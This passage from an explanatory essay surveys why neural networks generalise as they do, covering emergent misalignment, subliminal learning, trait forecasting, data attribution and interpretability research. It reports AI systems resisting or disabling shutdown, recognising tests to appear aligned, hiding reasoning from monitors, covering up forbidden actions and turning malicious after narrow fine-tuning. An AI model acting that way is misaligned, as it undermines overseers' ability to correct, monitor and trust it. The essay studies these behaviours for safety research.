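- Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model *raised* them to 15.3%.

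A single "evil" direction therefore can't explain every case. Wang and colleagues had also found that training on insecure code and training on bad advice produced different patterns of misbehaviour, so the disagreement is partly about how much the cases share. Researchers can use distance to predict where a behaviour will spread, but only if they already know which behaviour to look for. They couldn't have used it to predict that insecure code would lead to praise for Nazis. The persona account gives a reason to expect malice, but is less exact about which prompts will produce it.

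The behaviour is also hard to measure consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. In Nadaf's experiments, the contrast between insecure code and code written on request disappeared. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the same code presented as teaching material. An explanation of emergent misalignment has to account for these findings as well as the original result.

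### Traits that pass through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a person can at least see that the training examples are bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the student sometimes picked up the obsession and used phrases like "Purrfect!" when answering questions.

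The trait passes on only if the teacher and student start from the same model. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let the student's parameters be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is small, and let J describe how the outputs for the number lists change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is

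ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. A small training step on the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different weights, δ is large and the approximation fails.

In these experiments the teacher differs from the student in its instructions, not its weights. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues showing that such an instruction acts much like a vector added to the model's activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. It also cites Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

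The calculation does not predict which of the teacher's traits the student will pick up. The student can move closer to the teacher overall without changing what it says about cats, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect varies greatly from one animal to another. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

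### Forecasts and their scores

Evans ended his talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviour in advance instead of discovering it by accident. Hunter and colleagues tested this directly. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each trait in turn. They then measured how much every other trait changed, and compared the changes with several kinds of forecast:

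| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average change in the same model after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
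| The reverse experiment (train on the second trait, measure the first) | 0.18 |

The most accurate forecast came from running the experiment on other models, which requires no understanding of why the traits are connected. Predicting the average change seen after other training was also more accurate than Claude's forecast, although this method ignores which trait the model is learning. In one model, this worked because almost any fine-tuning pushed the model back towards its state before assistant training.

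Hunter and colleagues gave Claude various hypotheses to reason from, including that models prefer the simplest feature that fits the data. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no hypothesis was clearly better than letting Claude use its own judgement.

Some of the changes would have been hard to guess. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training a model to claim it was sentient strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation. But the study ran each combination only once. The examples of one trait also inevitably contained hints of others, so some of the changes may come from their wording.

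In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how a dataset would affect a model without training the model on it. They averaged the model's activity over the training examples and added a multiple of this average to its activity while it answered test questions. The table gives their results for a 14-billion-parameter model and four datasets that carried hidden preferences. The percentages show how often the model named the item as its favourite.

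| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close, the third greatly underestimated the change, and the fourth got the direction wrong. These results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best. The method still did better than searching the data for keywords or asking another model to judge it, neither of which detected anything.

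### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If nobody can predict a behaviour, it would still help to find out which examples caused it. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead. For a behaviour measured by φ and a training example with loss L, the estimated influence is

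−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where H describes the curvature of the training loss. The estimate is large if training on the example moves the parameters in a direction that affects the behaviour.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) applied this to emergent misalignment, using datasets in which half the examples were bad. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential ones and retrained the model, which became substantially less "evil". Training on only the 10–20% ranked highest could make it worse than training on everything. Rankings improved when φ measured activity along an "evil" direction instead of the model's answer to one question. A shortcut that skipped the gradients was 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely in the cases where people most need help, when the training data were very different from the test questions, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

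Retraining can show that a ranking is useful, but not whether it finds all the right examples. To measure that, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so that they knew which documents each answer came from. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents ranked in the top N. With one document per fact, a standard method called TRAK found about 90%. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced this almost to zero. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

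Part of the problem was the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so once p reaches 0.99 for a fact, the tokens the model learned it from get only a hundredth of the weight. The methods then average over the whole document, which dilutes the contribution of the few relevant tokens. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised accuracy by 35 to 72 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but a tendency towards malice lacks the clear source that an invented fact has.

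### Do theories of test error apply?

Generalisation bounds cover only examples like those in training, so they can't distinguish a model that is malicious in general from one that only writes insecure code, or a ship classifier that relies on hulls from one that relies on water.

Ideas about inductive bias are more relevant. "Be malicious" seems simpler than "be malicious when writing code" because it has no condition. But simplicity depends on what the model already represents. A pretrained model may need only a small change to become malicious, while a network with random weights has no malicious character to strengthen. Much of the relevant bias is learned during pretraining, and theorists have no formula for it.

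Researchers can measure some of what a language model will generalise from its training, using gradients much as the neural tangent kernel does. Nadaf calculated how the first training step on insecure code would shift the model's preference between good and bad answers to unrelated questions. Across questions, the calculated shifts correlated at almost 0.8 with the actual shifts up to 375 steps later. However, the calculation mostly identified questions on which the model's preference was easy to move. The first steps on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material differed by only about 7%, and a step on harmless conversation pushed slightly more directly towards bad answers than either.

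## How much of the delay comes from the way research is done?

In Hunter and colleagues' study, the best way to predict what fine-tuning would do to a model was to run the same fine-tuning on other models. This requires no theory, and most of deep learning has advanced the same way. Perhaps explanations are scarce because engineers did not need them, conferences rewarded other work, or too few people were looking. Each possibility implies that progress should have been faster at certain times or in certain places, so we can partly test them against the historical record.

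### Trial and error worked

Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (using clear terms), epistemic rigour (establishing knowledge through proofs and controlled experiments) and operational rigour (building systems that perform reliably). In modern deep learning, operational rigour comes first because engineers can use benchmarks to improve a network without knowing why a change helped.

In confirmatory research, someone makes a prediction and then tests it. In exploratory research, which Nguyen thinks is more common in AI, researchers start with a network that works, change something and see what happens. If halving the step size raises accuracy by a percentage point, engineers will keep the change, but the result fits many explanations. Some of the clearest findings about small networks came from confirmatory work. For example, Jeong and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy that restricted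 networks could reach and then trained them.

Nguyen adds that many findings are fragile. Two implementations of the same algorithm can perform quite differently, and conclusions about which method is best often change with the set-up. Theorists then have few stable facts to explain. For example, the path norm fell as training sets grew when networks were trained with SGD, but not with Adam.

All this explains why engineers did not wait for a theory. It explains less well why theorists failed to find one, since many of them worked on generalisation bounds for years. Nagarajan and Kolter gave an example in which no bound based on uniform convergence can work, and more demand from engineers would not have removed that obstacle.

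### What the field rewarded

Breiman thought the field overvalued theorems, and Rahimi and Recht thought it overvalued benchmarks. They could both be right, since a reviewer can see fairly quickly that a proof is difficult or a score is higher, but needs longer to judge whether a simple explanation is correct. These are insiders' impressions, though, and testing them would require comparing conference acceptance rates for simple explanatory papers with those for papers that offer difficult proofs or higher scores.

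One prominent case, the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, points the other way. It is easy to describe and needed no difficult proof, yet it won a best-paper award at a leading conference in 2017 and became the starting point for much later theory. Simon and colleagues describe a different problem, that useful intuitions have circulated among theorists without anyone stating them clearly. They think newcomers could enter the field much more easily than they do now.

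There is better evidence that researchers sometimes measured the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity from a limited number of dictionary items. The scores improved, but the team could not say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given just after the post appeared, Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of 2024.

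The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from dictionary items would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The team now believes it would have progressed much faster had it used such tests from the start. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the same people used the same technique with a different measure of success, but it relies on the team's own assessment.

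Weak checking may also have caused delay. Cammarata says that the circuit used to introduce superposition in *Zoom In* was the only example the researchers showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. If the new reading of that circuit is correct, a mistake about one example influenced the field for about six years, although there was other evidence for superposition, including Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. Cammarata also blames weak tools and design problems in the original network, which are technical rather than social causes.

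### Changing models and closed models

Simon and colleagues think neural networks are arguably more mysterious now than they were one or two decades ago, because practice has advanced faster than theory. In 2016, a typical puzzle was how to explain a classifier that processed an image once and returned ten scores. A current language model may generate thousands of tokens and use several tools before it answers. Each token depends partly on chance and becomes part of the input for the next, so explaining one pass through the network is no longer enough to explain the answer.

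Researchers don't need the newest models to study why networks generalise. The classifiers of 2016 have not changed, and researchers still cannot fully explain them. The phenomena to be explained have also become more stable in some ways. Simon and colleagues report that, as engineers settled on similar methods, the same phenomena appeared across more kinds of network. Some design improvements even made networks easier to study, as Cammarata found after adding newer ones to an old image classifier.

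Closed models are a more definite obstacle. Google DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. The Google DeepMind researchers could only speculate about why, because they had no access to the internals of a competitor's model.

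Access can also make discoveries easier. Google DeepMind attributes some of the success of Jack Lindsey's then five-person team at Anthropic to being among the first to examine each new model and having its private training records. Outsiders can study open models instead, and Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in open models with up to trillions of parameters. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs.

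The laboratories' own teams had the weights, the training data and large amounts of computing power, but they did not come much closer to full explanations. Closed models are therefore probably not the main cause of the delay.

### The number of researchers

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability, the approach Google DeepMind now recommends, had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Neither figure includes the theorists who study generalisation.

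The field was tiny for most of its short history, and it may have had too little time. But if a lack of people had been the main problem, the ambitious programme should have looked more promising as the field grew. Wiblin reports that Nanda instead considers the most ambitious version of that programme "probably dead".

The field's growth doesn't clearly show whether adding researchers speeds up progress, because for a time much of the field concentrated on sparse autoencoders, and a hundred people improving one technique explore fewer possibilities than ten groups with different ideas.

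AI agents may soon provide a better test of whether labour was the bottleneck. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions in the study by Tigges and colleagues, and Cammarata proposes using them to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a much larger scale. If labour was the bottleneck, explanations of whole circuits should now accumulate quickly.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a similar task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example of this approach is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

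Lindsey's team took one prompt suggesting a test and another suggesting a real user, and calculated the direction in which the model's activity differed between them. When they subtracted this direction during the alignment tests, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind notes that the direction in such experiments might itself contain something related to misalignment, and so produce the behaviour it seems to reveal. Lindsey's team doubts that this happened here.

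Some of the team's reasons for the change are about difficulty. It was disappointed by how far ambitious work had got, both its own and other people's, and it lists several obstacles:

- **Superposition across layers.** A network may spread a feature over several layers, so that no single layer shows all of it.
- **Persistent errors in dictionaries.** Larger dictionaries pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests that the error contains real features and not just noise.
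- **Self-repair.** This is the "hydra effect", which makes the results of ablation hard to interpret.
- **Longer computations.** Conversations, random sampling and the use of tools all add steps that an explanation has to cover.

The team suspects that networks have a readable part, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Past successes mostly concerned the readable part. If this is right, researchers could explain the broad outline of a model's behaviour with fairly little effort, but each further improvement to the explanation would take more work than the last.

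Another reason for the new approach is that models now show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as recognising tests, so researchers can study it directly. The team also thinks that human-level AI might arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would produce useful results by then. It says that the promise of the new approach is a stronger argument than the disappointments of the old one.

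Anthropic's announcement a year later puts more weight on urgency. Lindsey describes a shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour.

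Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. More progress has come from translating a model's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together to do this. One copy describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but the model did not mention this in its answer.

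This training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, although they became more informative as training went on. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The two announcements came too late to explain why progress was slow before 2025. They are better evidence that the problem is hard, since both teams had good access to models and wanted the ambitious programme to succeed. The announcements could still slow future work on the basic questions. Google DeepMind now wants a stronger justification for studying toy models and very small language models, although the most complete explanations so far come from networks of that size.

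The changes also don't mean that Anthropic has dropped its best-known target. In April 2025 Amodei hoped to succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and the company's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems in a model reliably. Monitors and investigations serve that goal more directly than a full list of mechanisms would. Lindsey's team still studies how models generalise, to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

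### The case for continuing the ambitious programme

Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop. Its advice is about what one more researcher should do, given that curiosity-driven work already attracts many people.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected effects at all. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team behind the piece concedes that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team also warns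 that researchers can spend months on an idea that leads nowhere, so it suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has produced a testable prediction.

Another objection, from the forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, yet the results have to compete in tests with simpler methods that ignore those internals. If one method detects 90% of harmful requests and reveals how the model recognises them, while another detects 92% but explains nothing, a test of detection favours the second. Over time, such tests would select for high scores rather than understanding. The post cites natural language autoencoders as a warning, because nobody can trace a description back to the part of the model's activity that led to it, and the description may be invented.

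This is a real risk, but the tests do not have to be about detection. Google DeepMind recommends an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict how a small change to a prompt will affect the model's answer. An ambitious method that achieved its aims should do well on such tasks.

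Cammarata's argument for continuing is more technical. If most neurons in current models are readable, researchers stopped examining networks directly because of a misunderstanding, and the errors of dictionaries no longer matter much. This would weaken two of Google DeepMind's four obstacles, but not the other two, self-repair and the length of the computations, which may be harder to overcome.

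### Is the delay normal?

Everything so far assumes that progress has been slow by some reasonable standard. Simon and colleagues, like LeCun in the dispute with Rahimi, point out that technology has often come before the science that explains it. They give steam engines and aeroplanes as examples. They also compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits accurately long before anyone could derive them. The gaps varied a great deal:

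| What came first | What explained it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | 112 years |
| Kepler's first two laws, 1609 | Newton's *Principia*, 1687 | 78 years |
| The Wright brothers' aeroplane, 1903 | Prandtl's theory of wings, 1918 | 15 years |

Whether a theory of neural networks is late depends on when one starts counting. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their work on backpropagation 40 years ago, but Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment is only ten years old, and the largest language models are newer still. The comparison fits almost any outcome, because one can choose the starting point and the range runs from 15 to 112 years. It also includes only cases in which someone eventually found a theory, so it can't show how likely that is.

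Nguyen claims the opposite, that reliable technology typically grows out of theory, and regards deep learning as an exception. Radio is one good example of theory coming first, since Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves in the 1860s, more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced them.

There are also reasons to expect neural networks to take less time to explain than steam engines or planets did. Researchers have full access to a network and can repeat its training with one thing changed, whereas Kepler had only one solar system to observe. Simon and colleagues reply that the obstacle was always the complexity of how the details interact, not a lack of access to them. The historical comparison is a good reason not to conclude from ten years without a theory that there will never be one. But it does not explain why particular attempts failed, and there are more specific reasons in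 the cases of generalisation bounds and sparse autoencoders.

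## What would count as a basic answer?

A basic answer would use the data, architecture and training method to predict what a neural network will learn and how well it will generalise. It would be coarse in the same way as Carnot's theory, which did not describe any particular steam engine in detail but set a limit on how much work an engine could get from its heat. Researchers have worked towards at least four different standards of explanation, and meeting one does not mean meeting the others.

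| Standard | What someone could do with it | What it would leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A non-vacuous generalisation bound | Guarantee a minimum accuracy on new examples like those in training | Why training found such a network, what it detects, and what it does with other kinds of example |
| A mathematical theory of training | Choose training settings and datasets with much less trial and error | What the learned features mean |
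| An estimate of a network's behaviour, deduced from its weights | Calculate how often it fails, even if nobody has seen it fail | Possibly everything a person would find illuminating |
| A list of named features and circuits | Look for a known concept, and strengthen or remove it | How the parts combine, why they formed, and what the list has missed |

Researchers already have non-vacuous bounds for some image classifiers and language models, but both original questions remain open, so a bound alone can't be a basic answer.

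A list of features has the opposite weakness, because it describes one trained network and predicts nothing about the next. Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. They find this natural, since engineers train networks to do things nobody can write a formula for, such as telling dogs from cats by their pixels.

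### Seven requirements for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues set out what they want from learning mechanics in seven requirements:

- **Fundamental.** The theory should start from the equations of training. Researchers may assume things about the weights along the way, but should eventually derive them.
- **Mathematical.** It should make exact statements about quantities.
- **Predictive.** Simple, repeatable experiments should confirm each major result.
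- **Comprehensive.** One picture should cover the training process, the representations and the final weights. It should still leave out detail, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world.
- **Intuitive.** It should make deep learning less mysterious, and prefer simple insight to technical complexity.
- **Useful.** Engineers should be able to build on it as they build on physics.
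- **Humble.** It should state where it stops working.

No existing result meets all seven criteria. The Chinchilla scaling law is mathematical, predictive and useful, but researchers fit its constants to data rather than deriving them from theory. The equations for networks without a nonlinear step are fundamental and intuitive, but those networks are poor at classifying photographs. μP, the rule for transferring step sizes from narrow networks to wide ones, may come closest, but it doesn't predict test error or features.

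Simon and colleagues expect their theory, learning mechanics, to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. The network that learned to add modulo 113 could easily be one of these, so the theory might meet its own modest aims without covering the network that researchers understand best.

They also list ten open problems, which they expect such a theory to solve within the next decade:

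- **Generalisation.** Does training minimise some measure of complexity? How does the curvature of the loss affect features and test error?
- **Concepts.** How should researchers define a feature? In what sense do differently trained models learn similar representations?
- **Data.** What would a theory of natural data look like? Can anyone predict scaling exponents in advance?
- **Training.** Which deep, nonlinear networks can theorists solve exactly? Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones? Can theorists explain or eliminate every training setting? What makes one version of gradient descent better than another?

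Predicting exponents is an unusually clear problem because its answer is a number that anyone can check. For several of the other problems, part of the work is deciding what the question should be. For example, Simon and colleagues leave open whether the right measure of complexity is program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else. They consider choosing a measure of similarity the central difficulty in the problem of similar representations.

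### Explanation as an estimate

Researchers usually estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random examples. If the network is right half the time, an estimate from 10,000 examples is typically within half a percentage point of its true accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate the accuracy from the weights instead. ARC would say that such a calculation explains the network's performance if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing.

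ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Every architecture should have an estimating procedure that does at least as well as sampling when it is given a suitable explanation for each setting of the parameters. Each explanation should be no longer than roughly the parameters.

ARC hopes to do much better than sampling for networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a network fails only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the failure rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ examples. Someone who knew from the weights that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately with about a million examples and multiply the results.

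ARC wants the estimate to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must not depend on assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. For example, a network that takes 20 binary digits has about a million possible inputs. Suppose a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, but it returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's procedure would correct the estimate for only those 100 inputs, giving 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, until someone supplied a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why.

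An explanation could contain the right average without explaining it. ARC therefore divides each input into two parts, chooses the first at random and asks for the average over the second. The explanation has to help with any choice of the first part, and it is generally too short to list the average for every choice.

An estimate can treat small errors in hundreds of neurons as independent unless there is evidence that they are not, whereas a compact proof has to allow for the worst case. But the estimate is not guaranteed to be right, and it will be wrong if the errors are related in a way nobody has noticed.

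### How far the estimates reach

The method works well for networks with random weights. If the sum that enters a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing negative sums with zero gives an average activation of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. This calculation doesn't require running the network on any inputs. Multiplying one layer's averages by the next layer's weights gives the average sums there, and repeating these steps through the network gives an estimate of the average output. The estimate is more accurate if the calculation also tracks how strongly the neurons vary together.

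*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks with four intermediate layers of 256 neurons. Its estimates were more accurate than sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, sometimes by a factor of over 100. The paper also proves that, for a fixed depth and a demanding enough level of accuracy, the advantage grows in proportion to the width, although the proof covers only neurons that apply a polynomial rule. The estimates did particularly well on rare events. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work on rare outputs, also reports that methods using a network's internals outperform naive sampling.

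Random networks have learned nothing, however. Trained ones are much harder, as ARC's *AlgZoo* demonstrates with networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly, with no estimate as good as sampling |

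For the smallest network, the researchers deduced the error rate almost exactly from the weights. By their count, the explanation relied on about 40 bits of surprising facts about the weights. Training plausibly needed about as many bits to select those weights, so they concluded that nothing was left to explain.

The researchers worked out roughly what five of the 432-parameter network's 16 neurons do. Three of these track the largest number so far with one position left out. Using this principle, they built a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons had too many connections to analyse in the same way. ARC says an estimate as good as sampling for this network would be a major research breakthrough, even though the CIFAR-10 classifier from Recht's lecture has over 300 times as many parameters.

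ARC acknowledges that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and use it in an estimate. Part of the answer has to come from observation, because nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC accepts sampling for facts about the world and wants to rule it out only for facts about the network. For the ship classifier, someone would still have to count how often ships are in dry dock, but should be able to work out from the weights how the network would classify them.

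In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's new executive director describes how far researchers are from this for today's largest models. Someone who gives GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems can measure how often it solves them, but cannot calculate that rate from how the model works. The director thinks a good explanation very probably exists, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding it is not much harder than training the model. The director also estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

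### Four tests

These standards measure different things, so progress is easier to judge by asking what someone should be able to predict. A forecast based on similar training runs can be accurate without explaining anything, so forecasts for these tests should be based on the data, the architecture and the training method.

| Test | How far current work gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict before training that a network will generalise from true labels but not from random ones | Kernel theory predicts test error for very wide networks whose features stay fixed. For ordinary networks, a measure based on random weights ranked three datasets correctly | A dependable figure for the test error of networks that learn features |
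| Predict a scaling exponent from the data | Cagnetta and colleagues succeeded for two collections of text | They needed trained models to measure one of the two quantities, and tested only short contexts |
| Predict which features form, and when | Jeong and colleagues calculated the features for combining permutations, and Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months | A general way to predict the timing, and a similar calculation for most of what large models learn |
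| Predict which of two rules a fine-tuned model will follow | For changes in traits, Claude's best forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the results | A theory that does better. Repeating the fine-tuning on other models reached 0.71 |

Anybody can pass the test with random labels if they know the labels are random. A fair version would give the theorist two copies of the same photographs, one with shuffled labels, without revealing which is which. A harder version would shuffle 20% or 40% of the labels and require the theorist to predict the resulting test error. Theorists can use bounds based on compression to tell the two copies apart, but only after someone has trained a network on each.

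The exponent is the cleanest of the four tests, and the one theory has come closest to passing. Passing it would still not be enough for a basic answer, because two language models could improve at the same rate with more data but respond differently to unusual requests.

Predicting a fine-tuned model's rule is the hardest, because it combines both original questions. The theorist has to know which concepts the model already has, which of them training will strengthen, and how they will affect answers to unfamiliar prompts. The ship classifier is a simpler case of the same problem. If every ship in the training photographs is at sea, a basic answer should let us predict whether the network will rely on hulls or on water.

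### Physics before it could explain the sun

A theory might fail these tests today only because it is young. Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory, made this argument to Lawrence Chan with a thought experiment in which people fear that the sun will destroy the earth, but have only the physics known before the Second World War. Someone might complain that none of the available tools explain the sun even approximately, and conclude that physicists are on the wrong track. Yet applying those same tools repeatedly led to modern particle physics. On this view, a theory explains only a tiny fraction of what people observe until it reaches a critical mass. Vaintrob thinks that sparse autoencoders, infinite-width limits and toy problems such as modular addition could play a similar part to those early tools.

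Chan replied that physicists of that time already knew a great deal about the sun. They knew from spectral lines what it was made of, and E = mc² suggested where its energy came from. Astronomers had found statistical relationships between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. They had also proposed two kinds of remnant a star could leave, and had a good idea of how long this would take.

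In Chan's view, deep learning theory in 2016 had a counterpart only to the last of these, because researchers knew roughly how well networks worked in practice. By 2026 it also had scaling laws, which resemble the relationships between stars' properties, and infinite-width limits, which roughly correspond to the proposed remnants. It still had almost no explanation of how gradient descent produces capable systems, which would be the counterpart to knowing the sun's composition or its source of energy.

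Chan wanted much more theory. He proposed that anyone who hopes to explain large parts of deep learning should be able to state an insight that earlier learning theory lacked, just as relativity and quantum mechanics brought new insights to physics. Otherwise they would need striking experimental results to overcome scepticism. He accepted that some groups had such insights. Singular learning theory, for example, holds that the older theory used the wrong notion of generalisation and overlooked the many directions in which a network's weights can change without affecting the loss.

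Vaintrob offered one for mean-field theory. Kernel theory describes small departures from a trivial starting point, in which features do not change. Mean-field theory allows other starting points. Vaintrob said it reproduces the correct algorithm for modular addition, which kernel theory does not.

The comparison with physics doesn't show whether deep learning theory is on the right track, because a theory that will never work also explains very little at first. Chan's requirement is more useful because researchers can check it long before anyone can explain a language model. But an insight still has to lead to forecasts. Mean-field theory's success with modular addition is a start, though researchers already knew the algorithm when they applied the theory.

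### Could AI find the answer?

In 2026 AI systems proved major conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Those conjectures already had agreed, exact statements, so it was clear what a proof had to show. Neither of the two questions about neural networks has an agreed statement. An AI system could prove that training minimises some measure of complexity, and a computer could check the proof, but that would not show that the measure explains why networks generalise from photographs.

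Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect breakthroughs to come from scientists who use AI or work with it. They first published this view in April 2026, before that year's best-known proofs, so it may underestimate what AI can do alone. But those proofs are weaker evidence about whether AI can choose the right definitions. *Returning to ARC* raises a similar doubt, that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, although ARC already uses AI extensively and plans to automate as much of its work as it can.

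The lack of an agreed statement matters less where someone has defined a numerical score for part of the problem. ARC has challenged researchers to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter network as well as sampling does with the same amount of compute. To score a method without using much compute, researchers add noise to the weights many times and average the method's squared error over the resulting networks, so that a lucky guess for one network does not earn a good score. An AI system could work on this before anyone settles what an explanation is. Scaling exponents are also a suitable target, provided the system has to predict results for new kinds of text. Otherwise it could find a formula that fits the known exponents without learning why they have those values.

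### Do people have to understand it?

An explanation could meet ARC's standard even if it were as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would read it rather than a person. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

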